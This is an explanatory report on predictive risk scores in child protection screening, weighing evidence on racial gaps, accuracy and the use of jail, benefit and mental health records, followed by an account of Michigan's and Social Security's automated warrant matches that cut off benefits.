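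Most of the change came from the highest-scoring reports, those from 18 to 20, where the racial gap narrowed by 6 points, or 65 percent, and stayed narrower. Across all reports, the gap fell sharply in the tool's first year and then gradually widened again. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the high-risk protocol, which is plausible because its default applies equally to Black and white families with the same score. Screeners also became more consistent with one another. Of the 29 who worked in both periods, a few had very large racial gaps before the tool, and fewer did afterwards. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince had found no significant gain in consistency, but they followed only 11 screeners.

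A smaller gap in investigations could mean that staff were overlooking Black children in danger. To check, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted the reports that screeners closed but that were followed by a foster care placement within six months. With the tool, these fell by about 3 per 1,000 reports for both groups, from 30 to 27 for Black families and from 15 to 12 for white families. If a later placement is a fair sign that screeners were wrong to close a report, Black children were still more than twice as likely as white children to be in a wrongly closed report.

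The researchers used compulsory investigations as a control group for removals, because the score plays no part in those investigations. The racial gap in removals within three months hardly changed in that group. Among the reports that screeners can close, it shrank by 1.7 points, or 48 percent of the original gap. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from a reduction of 3.5 points to no change, and it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

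Even a perfect screening tool could close only part of the racial gap in foster care placements. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for later maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for at most 19 percent of that difference. The rest arose later, from decisions by investigators, who in Allegheny never see the score.

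### Why the county quotes larger reductions

In its 2023 summary, the county listed much bigger effects. It cited Rittenhouse and colleagues for reductions of 46 percent in the investigation gap, 91 percent in the gap in opened cases and 73 percent in the removal gap. It cited Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince for reductions of 32, 92 and 100 percent in the same three gaps.

The numbers are real, but their scope is narrow. The 46 percent figure, from the June 2023 draft, applies to families with the same score. In that draft, Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated that the gap fell by 19 percent without adjusting for score, a figure the county left out. The 91 and 73 percent figures cover only families that staff had already chosen to investigate, and the tool affects which families they choose.

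The racial gap in removal rates among investigated families can narrow even if courts remove the same children. Suppose staff investigate 50 of 100 reported Black families, and courts remove children from 10 of them, a rate of 20 percent. Staff investigate 40 of 100 reported white families, and courts remove children from 4, a rate of 10 percent. If staff then stop investigating 10 white families who were never going to lose a child, the white rate rises to 4 in 30, or 13 percent. The gap narrows from 10 points to 7, although courts remove the same children as before. In the later versions of the study, removals were counted across all reports, whether or not staff investigated, and the reduction became 48 percent.

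The Stanford percentages also look more impressive than the changes in percentage points. The 32 percent reduction is a gap that narrowed from 5.0 points to 3.4. The 100 percent reduction refers to the removal gap, which went from 1.4 points to 0.9 points in the other direction, so white children became slightly more likely to be removed from their homes. The county's table does not mark either change as statistically significant. The 92 percent reduction in the gap for opened cases is significant, but it occurred while the county was opening fewer cases of every kind.

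The county saw "striking alignment" between these two studies and a Colorado trial, and it described the work of Rittenhouse and colleagues as independent. Most of the researchers worked separately, but Vaithianathan helped build the tools in all three studies.

### The tool acting alone

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) at Carnegie Mellon University used the scores of past reports to simulate screening by Allegheny's tool without any human judgment. The tool alone would have flagged about two thirds of Black children and about half of the others.

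Their figures for actual decisions allow a comparison of three situations. The first two rows come from the reports that screeners were free to close.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | About 67% | About 50% (all other children) | About 17 points |

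Critics of the tool compare the last two rows, which shows what human judgment adds and so what the county would lose by automating the decision. Its builders compare the first two, which shows what the county gained or lost by adopting the tool. Both sides can be right, because staff who use the scores selectively can still narrow the racial gap in decisions even if the scores themselves have a wide one.

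Screeners and the score make different mistakes. When screeners relied on their own judgment, they investigated Black families more often than white families with the same score. The score ranks more Black families as high-risk because of what the linked records contain. When screeners combined the two, the default of investigating high-scoring families brought in white families they used to miss, and they discounted some high scores that rested on old or irrelevant records. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), written by one of the study's researchers, describes a worker who thought that a prison stay ten years earlier had nothing to do with the family's present situation.

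The simulation shows whether the racial gap would widen or narrow if staff stopped overriding the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the simulation purely theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to act without people. They are right about the county's intent, but the high-risk protocol moves the process some way towards automation.

The Carnegie Mellon results changed when the researchers repeated the work with updated records in their *Extended Analysis* (2022). The gap between Black and white children was 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 with it, so the improvement nearly disappeared. The tool alone was again more unequal than staff using it. But while the original analysis found the tool alone 4.5 percent more accurate than staff, the new one found it 2 percent less accurate. The finding about race is therefore more secure than any claim about whether people or the formula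 make better predictions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points the same way on race. It found that after the launch, the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Chouldechova had earlier worked with Vaithianathan on a study of how the tool was developed.

The 2023 Stanford data show that the unadjusted racial gap in investigations doubled, from 6.7 to 13.5 percentage points, a change the county's summary omits. Before the tool, staff investigated 49 percent of Black children and 42 percent of white children. With the later version, they investigated 57 percent of Black children and 43 percent of white children.

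The adjusted gap narrowed over the same period because it compares children with the same risk score. Staff increasingly treat a Black child and a white child with a score of 19 alike, but the adjusted gap leaves out the inequality that arises when more Black children score 19. That inequality grows as staff follow the scores more closely, as the simulation would suggest. The pandemic, a changing mix of reports and the wider low-risk protocol may also have contributed. Rittenhouse and colleagues' data end in September 2019, so their raw estimate does not cover these months.

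### Trials that randomise

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills 2026) is the strongest test of whether a score protects children. It took place in a Colorado county where teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. Grimon and Mills randomly chose which of 4,681 reported families the teams could look up in a scoring tool. The tool uses past child welfare records to give a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of foster care within two years. The teams looked up the score in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available, and they were free to ignore it.

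Grimon and Mills measured outcomes independently of the agency by linking the children to statewide hospital records and counting later admissions for conditions that often accompany maltreatment. Children whose families had a score available had 21 percent fewer injury admissions than the control group; an earlier draft reported 29 percent. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small change on average, with the benefit concentrated among the worst-affected 1 percent of children.

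Agencies rarely have evidence this strong, with scores assigned at random and injuries recorded by doctors. The effect is still surprisingly large. Teams investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without the tool, so any benefit had to come from investigating different families. Even if an investigation prevented every later injury, teams would have had to shift their visits to families who accounted for an extra 21 percent of all injuries, or 42 percent if it prevented only half. The direction of the result is more believable than its exact size, especially since the estimate fell from 29 to 21 percent between drafts.

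Teams with the tool shifted investigations towards children who later proved to be in more danger, including many whom the score did not single out. Unexpectedly, they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. From the teams' written notes, Grimon and Mills conclude that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could discuss how the new allegation fitted it. They estimate that the tool alone would have done worse than workers using it, and that requiring an investigation above some score would not have helped. If they are right, Allegheny's default may not be what protects children, though it may narrow the racial gap.

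The trial provides limited evidence about race. Black children made up only 4 percent of the sample. If that share holds for reports, they accounted for fewer than 200, split between two groups. Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool halved gaps in child harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but the estimates are not statistically significant at the usual thresholds. Allegheny County's 2023 summary marked the reduction in hospital disparities from an earlier version as significant. The evidence is firmer that, with the tool, workers investigated low-scoring Black children significantly less often, at rates close to those for other low-scoring children. Grimon and Mills could not detect an offsetting increase in harm.

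Vaithianathan and her colleagues built this tool too, and the trial is part of a research programme that she and Putnam-Hornstein lead. However, Grimon and Mills work at other universities, registered their plan before the analysis, and received funding from a Princeton research centre.

The Northampton County trial tested scores at a different point in the process. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) followed 4,752 reports over 14 months. The supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny received a score alongside the usual records for some reports and only the records for others. With the score, the agency placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services for them, while little changed for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps,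 but a trial of this size can miss modest differences. None of the three researchers helped build the Allegheny tool.

Douglas County, Colorado, ran a trial of a similar tool. According to Grimon and Mills, the researchers found slightly shorter team discussions and some change in how often teams investigated. The pandemic disrupted the trial, which was too small to tell a real effect on children from chance, so it is not evidence for or against the scores.

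### Is more foster care a benefit?

The rise in foster care placements in Northampton seems like a success if the additional children were in danger at home. Their scores cannot establish this, because such models usually predict foster care placement rather than danger. Allegheny hides its scores from investigators because a high score might itself prompt a removal. The Northampton trial suggests that this can happen, since placements rose specifically in high-scoring cases when supervisors saw the scores.

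The fall in later reports is some evidence that children benefited, but part of it may be automatic, because a teacher or neighbour cannot report a child's treatment at home while the child is living somewhere else. Reports would therefore fall even if the placements did no good. Services have the opposite effect because they bring families into contact with more professionals who must report suspicions, so a fall despite that would be encouraging. Hospital records like those in the Colorado trial would be a better test than later reports.

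Research on whether foster care helps children is mixed. Economists have compared similar children whose cases happened to go to stricter or more lenient investigators. Joseph Doyle found in 2007 that Illinois children on the borderline of placement generally did better if they stayed at home. Max Gross and Jason Baron (also of the Northampton trial) found in 2022 that temporary placement in Michigan improved children's safety and schooling. Whether extra placements help probably depends on the quality of the foster care and on what the agency offers families who keep their children, both of which vary by county.

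In the Colorado trial, injuries fell without any rise in investigations of high-scoring families. A score can apparently protect children without drawing more of the highest-risk families further into the system, which weakens the case for seeking more placements.

### The harm in an investigation

Critics object to most evaluators' assumption that an unnecessary investigation does little harm. A family often never learns about a report that the agency closes without investigating, but an investigation brings an official into the home, and the parents know they could lose their child. About 37 percent of American children go through an investigation before adulthood, according to research that Grimon and Mills cite. An investigation also leaves a record that can raise the family's score the next time someone reports them.

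Rittenhouse and colleagues concede that nobody knows the harms and benefits of an investigation or how these differ by race, but they argue that the tool helps overall because it reduces two kinds of error. Investigations not followed by a foster care placement within six months fell by 4 percent for both Black and white families, and missed cases fell by more. Among the highest-risk families, however, investigations without a placement became more common. They think this trade-off is worthwhile because an investigation can bring services, while a missed case can leave a child in serious danger.

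Their conclusion depends on treating foster care as the sign that an investigation was necessary. If courts remove Black children more readily than white children in similar danger, as the Michigan research suggests, some of the "missed" Black children were not in unusual danger, and some "correct" investigations were not needed. The measure the builders use to check the tool for racial bias could be biased in the same way.

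Among children who met the high-risk criteria in the Stanford data, staff investigated 508 of every 1,000 before the tool and 819 with its later version. For about half of the 819, the family went through an investigation and no case was opened. Yet the number of high-risk children whom courts removed from their homes within 180 days fell from about 97 per 1,000 before the tool to about 82 with it, counting both the reports staff investigated and those they closed. The extra investigations may have prevented some removals by getting help to families earlier. They may also have had little effect, since removals after compulsory investigations of equally high-scoring children fell from 92 to 82 per 1,000 over the same years.

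Whether the racial gap widened depends on which event counts as the harm. With the tool in use, the raw gap between Black and white children doubled in investigations but fell from 2.1 to 1.2 percentage points in removals, counted across all reported children. The share of reported Black children who were investigated rose from 49 to 57 percent, which supports critics who regard an investigation as an injury in itself. Courts removed 4.5 percent of reported Black children, down from 5.9 percent before the tool. The county can cite that drop in its defense, though it cannot show how much of it the score caused.

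## Do jail and benefit records make the scores better?

The tool with the best evidence of protecting children, the one in the Colorado trial, uses no jail records. Allegheny County's tool combines child protection files with records from the jail, juvenile probation and mental health services. A county that links those records pays more, risks more false matches and intrudes further into people's lives, so it needs to show that the scores improve.

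*The Devil is in the Details* (2023) is an audit of the Allegheny tool by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which does statistical work for truth commissions and international courts. It reports that child protection agencies in at least 11 American states were using predictive tools by 2021. It also tests how the Allegheny tool's accuracy changes when some of the linked records are left out.

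### What each tool draws on

All the tools below use child protection records. The table shows what else goes into them.

| Tool | Justice records | Benefit and housing records | Health and birth records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny, Version 1 | Jail, juvenile probation | Cash and food benefits | Mental health and drug treatment, with diagnoses |
| Allegheny, Version 2 | Jail, juvenile probation | None | Whether and when a person had such treatment; birth records |
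| Allegheny, Hello Baby | Justice system records | Homelessness services | Birth records |
| Allegheny, housing | Jail, courts, juvenile probation | Assisted housing, homelessness services | Mental and physical health care |
| Colorado trial | None | Limited social services data | None |
| Douglas County, Colorado | Juvenile justice and open court cases | Payments, denials, sanctions | None |
| Northampton County | None | None reported | Parents' mental health |
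| Los Angeles County | None | None | None |
| Oregon (since dropped) | None | None | None |

Douglas County's tool relies most on benefit records. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) lists 460 candidate predictors, of which 218 concern benefits. By contrast, Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2022), in *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, took all 292 predictors from the child protection agency's own files. Oregon's Department of Human Services did the same for its 2019 tool.

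Northampton County officials told the county council that their model was trained on the department's case records and did not use criminal history, the news site LehighValleyNews.com reported in *New AI tool helps Northampton Co*. A leaflet by Safe and Stable Futures, a group that campaigns for such tools, also says the model runs on the county's existing child welfare data.

These tools advise staff, but when officials demonstrated Northampton's, its score nearly determined the outcome in some cases. If a screener wanted to close a report and the score was 8 or less, the supervisor could close the report without reading the file.

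Allegheny's tool uses more kinds of records than the tools in Colorado and Los Angeles, but it does not rank families better. Version 2 had an AUC of 76 percent, the same as the Colorado tool, while the Los Angeles model reached 83 percent. Grimon and Mills cite a lower figure for Allegheny, 72 percent, from an internal county report.

The comparison is rough, because AUC depends on the families being scored as well as on the model. Reports are easier to rank in a county where they range from trivial to severe than in one where most look alike. The Colorado developers also trained their model on about 500,000 records from across the state, while Allegheny's used 32,224 from one county. Grimon and Mills think the larger sample made up for the narrower range of predictors. If they are right, a county might improve its scores as much by pooling child protection records with its neighbours as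 by linking its own jail records.

Linked records should help most with families that have had no previous contact with child protection. In the Colorado trial, 29 percent of children came from such families, so the tool had little information about them beyond ages and household details. A parent's jail record might be the only warning on file. To test this, a county would need to measure accuracy separately for these families, which the Version 2 report does not do.

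Justice records can still enter a decision when the score leaves them out. The Colorado teams looked up each family's contact with the justice system themselves and discussed it alongside the score.

### Why Allegheny's own figures do not settle it

Allegheny seems to offer a test of whether benefit records help, because Version 1 used them and Version 2 did not. Version 2's AUC is a point or two lower than the overstated figure the builders first reported for Version 1, but 6 points higher than the corrected figure of 70 percent.

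Neither comparison is reliable, because Vaithianathan and colleagues also changed other predictors and switched from ordinary logistic regression to LASSO. On the Version 2 data, the choice between those two methods alone changed the AUC by 12 points, a difference large enough to hide any effect of the benefit records. Those records were dropped because old and current files didn't match, so their removal isn't evidence about their value.

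The Douglas County report does not isolate the effect of benefit records either. The tool's builders compared three fitting methods and fitted models with and without 41 predictors related to race, but every model in the comparison they present includes benefit records. Those records may also be unreliable, since the ACLU auditors say Colorado's benefits database has had systematic errors for decades.

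### Taking records out and refitting

To test how much each group of records helps, the ACLU auditors removed one group at a time and kept everything else the same. Each time, they refitted the model by the county's own procedure and measured the AUC. The county supplied the data, which were close to the records behind Version 2.

| Records left out | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 73.9% |
| Juvenile probation | 73.7% |
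| All "ever" predictors, such as ever having been in jail | 73.7% |
| Mental health and drug treatment | Less than 1 point lower |
| All three groups | Less than 1 point lower |

With juvenile probation records, the model correctly ranks 739 of every 1,000 pairs of children, compared with 737 without them. The margin of error on the Version 2 AUC was more than a point in each direction, so a loss this small is hard to tell from no loss.

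The likely reason is that the fields overlap. A family with a child on probation often has other entries in the file, such as earlier reports or a truancy allegation. Without the probation fields, LASSO can put more weight on the fields that remain.

Average accuracy hardly changed, but the results for particular families did. Among families with a probation history, the share that the tool labelled high-risk fell by over 10 percent when the juvenile probation records were left out. Two models can therefore be equally accurate but flag different people. The auditors conclude that choosing between them is a policy decision, which a county should not leave to its model builders.

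The builders' own choices support this conclusion. As the auditors point out, they picked the largest LASSO penalty whose AUC was within one standard error of the best, which favours a simpler model over a slightly more accurate one. In Douglas County, the builders chose LASSO over a tree-based model that performed better, because LASSO was easier to run and explain. It is hard to argue that a small loss of accuracy is acceptable for simplicity but not for fairness.

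The audit leaves part of the question open. None of its tests removed every jail record, because dropping the "ever" predictors still left the number of months a parent had spent in jail. The auditors also could not measure what benefit records add, because the county had already removed them from that version.

AUC is also a poor measure of how much rare records add. If a record concerns one child in 50, only about one in 25 pairs of children includes such a child, so even a very informative record barely changes the AUC. This objection is stronger for a parent being in jail on the day of the call than for juvenile probation history, which is much more common.

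### Risk, or contact with agencies?

Even if a record raises the AUC, it may do so by measuring how closely public agencies watch a family. In an invented example, 1,000 parents with one child each have the same drug problem. Half get treatment through Medicaid and half pay a private clinic. The children are equally likely to come to serious harm, but teachers, nurses and benefit staff see more of the Medicaid group and report more of what they see.

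| | Treated through Medicaid | Treated privately |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 500 | 500 |
| Children who come to serious harm | 50 | 50 |
| Children whom a court removes | 40 | 15 |

The county's warehouse records only publicly funded treatment, so a model trained on removals would give the treatment record a positive weight. Removal follows in 8 percent of families with a record and 3 percent of those without. Used alone to rank these families, the record has an AUC of 62 percent for predicting removals but 50 percent for predicting harm, which is no better than guessing. Adding it would improve the model on the usual test, which is how well it predicts removals, but would only raise the scores of parents who used public treatment.

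The builders' main answer to this problem is that children with high scores also had more injuries in hospital records, which cover most children in the county whether or not their families use public programmes.

In Douglas County, the builders compared scores with later deaths and near-deaths. Children who scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely to have such an incident as those with lower scores. The ratio was 5.6 for Hispanic children and 1.4 for Black children, although the numbers were small. The incident records came from the child protection system's own files, so this check is less independent than the hospital one.

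These checks cover the whole score, so they cannot show what any one source contributes. The Colorado scores, which used no jail records, also rose with hospital measures of harm. To find out whether jail records track danger to children, a county would need to repeat the hospital comparison with a model that leaves out jail records.

Allegheny's housing tool, which helps staff assess people who need housing services, has the same problem in its targets. One of its models predicts a jail stay in the next 12 months. The other two, according to *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024), predict events that Medicaid paid for: a hospital stay for a mental health or addiction problem, and four or more emergency room visits. A person without Medicaid could have the same crises without being counted.

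### Other people's records, and old ones

Linking also increases the number of people whose past can raise a child's score. The ACLU auditors call this "risky by association". When the auditors scored children one by one, Black and non-Black families received most scores at similar rates. The county instead uses the highest score in the household, and under that rule the tool labelled 33 percent of Black households high-risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. Household size did not explain the gap, since Black households scored higher on average than other households of the same size.

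The county has a reasonable case for looking at every child. It already required staff to assess all the children on a report before the tool existed, and it concedes that the choice of which child to list as the alleged victim is somewhat arbitrary. Vaithianathan and colleagues, who built the tool, also found the high-risk flag about equally informative for Black and non-Black children. Flagged Black children were 3.1 times as likely to be removed as other Black children, and the ratio for non-Black children was 3.2. But this comparison uses removals as the outcome, so it cannot rule out bias in the removals themselves.

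The county could show more than one number and still meet its duty to every child. The Colorado tool listed each child's score, displayed the highest most prominently, and gave the estimated chance of removal, which was 48 percent for a score of 20.

The auditors' complaint about old records concerns the "ever" predictors, which count a record no matter how old it is. In the county's data, 65 percent of reports on Black households included someone who had ever been in the county jail, compared with 40 percent of reports on other households. The figures were 27 and 9 percent for juvenile probation, and 97 and 80 percent for benefit programmes, which earlier versions of the tool used. Because nearly every reported Black household had a benefits record, having one does little to distinguish these households from each other.

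Dropping the "ever" predictors would hardly reduce accuracy, but it would narrow the racial gap only slightly. Among reports that named five or more people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of other households. Without those predictors, the gap would have shrunk from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

Safe and Stable Futures, by contrast, recommends that agencies keep old child protection reports for internal use, because a pattern may show only over several reports. That is a fair reason to keep repeated allegations of harm to a child, but a weak reason to count a parent's single jail booking from twenty years ago. Oregon's tool shows that a time limit is workable. It used only the previous 18 months of history, although this was because the state's database was new and older reports had less history behind them.

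The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when they published. The county generally defends the tool as an improvement on earlier practice. Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that before the tool, staff investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk reports while closing many of the riskiest. It also cites an ethics review by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, which found the tool appropriate largely because it was more accurate than existing practice. Erin Dalton of the department told StateScoop that the linked data contain biases but that the tools still help workers make less biased decisions than they would by instinct alone.

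This argument supports using a tool, but not including every record in it. If the tool is ethical because it is accurate, a record that adds almost no accuracy needs another justification.

### Parents with disabilities

Mental health records raise another problem, because many of the conditions they reveal count as disabilities under American law. The audited version had three predictors from these records: whether the child had any treatment history, whether the alleged perpetrator had any, and how long ago a parent had last used the services. The auditors found pairs of people in the data who were identical on every predictor except the alleged perpetrator's treatment history. The one with the history scored up to 3 points higher, enough to move a family from 15 to the high-risk threshold of 18.

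A parent who sees a private psychiatrist avoids the extra points. The records show treatment rather than illness, so a parent who seeks help can also score higher than one with the same condition who does not.

In 2019, the builders said they planned to bring back more mental health data, including the type and severity of the service. According to the auditors, the next version again included diagnoses. More detail could make the score fairer, since a yes or no counts counselling for attention deficit disorder the same as a hospital stay for psychosis, but it also brings the tool closer to scoring parents on a diagnosis.

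The Associated Press reported that the tool might flag parents with disabilities more often, and that the US Justice Department was looking into it. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* says the department worried that the tool was "forever flagging" such parents, and that this concern led the ACLU to examine it. HRDAG's account needs some caution because it lists race among the inputs, while the published Version 2 list has no such predictor. The page cites an article from November 2024 but reports no finding from the department. The county was still using the tool in October 2026.

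### Does the tool profile poor families?

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks made the best-known version of the argument about poverty in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*, which described the Allegheny tool as poverty profiling. Poor families depend on public services, whose records feed the score. Better-off families buy the same help privately, so it does not appear in the data warehouse.

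The county replied in January 2018 that it had invited Eubanks into the agency and that her account contained numerous inaccuracies. Later that year it introduced Version 2, which dropped benefit records, the most direct signs of poverty. The change addresses only part of her criticism, because Version 2 still uses neighbourhood poverty and whether Medicaid paid for the child's birth.

Even a tool without benefit records can single out poor families, because past child protection reports reflect who gets reported. Grimon and Mills estimate that the Colorado score alone would have directed more investigations at low-income and Hispanic children than workers using the score did. Because the score already left out most benefit data, the protection came from the workers' judgment.

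Oregon's developers reached a similar conclusion about race, arguing that deleting a sensitive field achieves little when other fields, such as the number of earlier reports, can stand in for it. They kept their predictors and set a different cut-off for each racial and ethnic group to spread the tool's errors more evenly. They reported that this balanced the errors much better, with a minimal loss of accuracy.

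## What happens when linked records decide who gets benefits?

A child protection score is an estimate that an official can discount, but benefit offices more often link records to establish a fact, such as a second income, a death or an arrest warrant. If the law attaches a consequence to that fact, a computer can apply it without anyone reviewing the case. Michigan automated food assistance decisions this way from the start of 2013 until a federal court stopped it two years later.

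### Michigan's warrant match

The federal government pays for food assistance, and the states run it. Federal law bars anyone who is fleeing to avoid prosecution or custody for a felony, but until November 2015 no federal rule defined "fleeing", and each state applied the ban in its own way. Michigan's 2011 law denied aid to anyone with an outstanding felony warrant, whether or not they were fleeing, and ordered the welfare department and the state police to compare their lists by computer.

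The comparison ran once a month. It looked for clients whose name, birth date, Social Security number and gender matched those of a wanted person, according to a hearing decision published by Michigan LARA (2013), the state's licensing and regulatory department. When it found a match, the welfare department's computer set the client's file to close, produced a notice and scheduled the payments to end, according to Judge Judith Levy's ruling in *Barry v. Corrigan* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan). No caseworker had to approve any of this. The police announced 4,562 matches in the first two months.

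Nobody checked whether the person was fleeing, whether the police were looking for them, or whether the warrant named the right person. In *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), the Sixth Circuit described what this meant for Walter Barry, a man with a mental disability who lived with his mother in Detroit and received $186 a month in benefits. In December 2012 the department told him that his benefits would stop. His mother took him to the Detroit police, who fingerprinted him and confirmed in writing that he had no record with them, and an administrative judge ordered the department to keep paying.

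In May 2013 an employee of the department's inspector general found a 1989 warrant in Barry's name in the state police database, so the caseworker closed his benefits case again. Barry sued in July, and only then did state lawyers tell his lawyer what the warrant was. It emerged that his brother, when arrested some 25 years earlier, had given police Barry's name. That October, someone emailed from a county address to say that the criminal case had ended in 1989 and that the warrant would come off the database. Eleven months later the inspector general's office phoned Barry's mother to say he had outstanding warrants. She took him to the police for the third time, and an officer found his name still in the system.

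The computer correctly matched Barry's benefit file to a warrant in his name, but the warrant was wrong, so stricter matching rules would probably not have helped. The inspector general's check missed the error because the employee looked in the same database that had produced the match. Only fingerprints, which came from outside the database, showed that he was the wrong man.

The department told Donitha Copeland that her benefits would end because of a warrant for writing bad cheques in Kalamazoo, where she had never been. She had reported the theft of her identity a month earlier. A sheriff warned her that if she turned herself in to the Detroit police, she might sit in jail for a long time before anyone moved her. With a volunteer lawyer's help, she travelled to Kalamazoo and spent eight hours in jail. She later returned for a hearing, where photographs showed that somebody else had written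 the cheques. Kenneth Anderson's warrant did concern him, over drugs that belonged to his nephew. But he was hardly a fugitive, because he needed oxygen 24 hours a day, could not walk unassisted, and had not been told about the warrant.

The department's notice told people that they or someone in their household was "not eligible for assistance due to a criminal justice disqualification", and that they should contact local police. It did not say whose conduct was at issue, what the charge was or which police force held the warrant. To find out which of the department's five kinds of criminal justice disqualification applied, a client had to work out that "BEM 204" meant a section of the staff manual and then get a copy. Phoning did not help, because a memo told staff not to disclose that a client was listed as a fugitive. Clients who cleared up the warrant often had to apply for benefits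 again, which the notice did not mention.

The state argued that mistakes were rare because hearings had reversed only 13 disqualifications between February 2013 and August 2014, fewer than one for every thousand of the roughly 20,000 people the policy affected in all. But that figure includes only people who could tell from the notice that there was something to contest, asked for a hearing, and won. Neither Copeland nor Anderson asked for a hearing.

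Levy ruled against the state in January 2015, and the Sixth Circuit upheld her decision in August 2016. Federal law forbids states to add their own conditions for food assistance, and Michigan had added one. To disqualify somebody, the state had to show that the person was fleeing to avoid prosecution for a felony and that the authorities were actively seeking them. The notices also violated the constitutional right to due process, because people could not tell from them whether they had grounds for a challenge.

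Michigan also argued that the fault lay with the police records and with the plaintiffs for not getting them corrected. The argument matters for any linked system because the agency that acts on a record is rarely the one that made it. Levy rejected it because the plaintiffs had lost no food benefits over the bad warrants until the welfare department used them. Under her reasoning, an agency that imports another agency's records is responsible for what it does with them.

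Since November 2015, states have had a choice of two tests. Under the longer one, there must be a felony warrant, the person must know about it or have had reason to expect it, the person must have done something to avoid arrest, and the police must intend to enforce the warrant within about a month. A computer can check the first condition, but someone has to ask about the others.

In January 2017 the state wrote to about 18,200 people it had disqualified, according to the ACLU of Michigan, whose lawyers helped bring the case. Most received $3,120 in food benefits, equal to 24 months at the average of $130 per person per month. About 500 were refused because the state had a second reason for disqualifying them. If nobody opted out, the payments came to about $55 million, close to the organisation's estimate of $60 million in *Food Assistance Cut Off Without Due Process*. Most people had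 lost fewer than 24 months of benefits, so the lump sum probably exceeded what they had lost because of the match.

### Social Security's warrant match

In 1996 Congress barred fleeing felons from Supplemental Security Income, the federal benefit for elderly and disabled people with little money. The Social Security Administration, which pays the benefit, began comparing its rolls with federal and state warrant databases that year. It treated anyone with an outstanding felony warrant as fleeing, including people who did not know about the warrant. From 2005 the ban also covered the retirement and disability insurance that the agency pays.

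Its procedure was better than Michigan's. Before stopping a payment, staff wrote to people to tell them about the warrant and explain how to appeal or ask for a waiver. But the payments stopped unless somebody intervened, so the system was still automatic.

The class action that ended this policy was named after Rosa Martinez, whom the Social Security Administration had confused with a woman wanted in Miami. A federal court approved the settlement in September 2009. *I-5-4-69. Martinez v. Astrue* (2011), the agency's instruction to its hearing staff, explains that the agency would stop benefits only for warrants with one of three offence codes: escape from custody, flight to avoid prosecution or confinement, and a combined code for both. People whose benefits it had stopped from 2007 onwards would get them back from the first month of the suspension. For those cut off between 2000 and 2006,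 it would only cancel what they still owed for past "overpayments" and let them ask for payments to resume from April 2009. The settlement did not cover warrants for breaking probation or parole, which other plaintiffs were challenging in a separate case.

A lawyer for the plaintiffs told the Los Angeles Times that "virtually none" of the people cut off were using their benefits to evade the police. Figures from the agency's own inspector general support this. *The Social Security Administration's Fugitive Felon Program and the Martinez Settlement Agreement* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2009) breaks down a list of 271,618 wanted people from October 2006. Only 1,982 of them, or 0.7 percent, were wanted for flight or escape. The others were not necessarily living openly, since someone wanted for burglary may also be in hiding, but the agency had no evidence either way because it had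 not asked.

The newspaper put the settlement at $500 million for as many as 200,000 people. That total is uncertain because, the inspector general cautioned, the press had used a rough figure from early in the negotiations, before the terms were set.

### How much did the match save?

Agencies usually defend matching by the money it saves. The inspector general estimated that the warrant match had kept or recovered $487.7 million: $83.4 million in Supplemental Security Income between 1996 and early 2003, and $404.3 million in retirement and disability insurance between 2005 and early 2008. The inspector general then estimated how much of this the settlement's rules would have allowed by multiplying the total by the share of people on the list whose warrants still counted under those rules. The table applies the same method to each group.

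| Reason for the warrant | Share of people on the list | Share of the savings |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking probation or parole | 38.6% | $188 million |
| Flight or escape | 0.7% | $4 million |
| Any other offence | 60.7% | $296 million |

About $192 million of the savings would have remained under the settlement, nearly all of it from probation and parole warrants. The other $296 million is money that the agency later agreed not to withhold based on a warrant alone, and some of it went back to the people affected. The $192 million figure is therefore the sounder estimate, but it is still rough because it assumes that each group lost the same average amount per person and leaves out what the agency spent on obtaining warrant lists, handling appeals and defending lawsuits.

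The inspector general had a case for the old policy. The list included 849 people wanted for homicide and 2,312 for sexual assault, and many taxpayers would object to paying them a monthly benefit. The office suggested that Congress could remove the word "fleeing" from the law, or limit the ban to violent and drug crimes, which covered about 21 percent of the list. Either change would have given the agency a clear legal basis for its match, but neither would have fixed warrants like Walter Barry's.

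Michigan had even less to gain from withholding food assistance, because the federal government pays for the benefits.

### What the 1988 matching act requires

Federal agencies began matching records on a large scale in the 1970s. In 1977 the federal welfare department compared the government's payroll with lists of families on welfare to find employees who were receiving payments improperly. Congress came to doubt that agencies were protecting people from the consequences of wrong data, and passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988.

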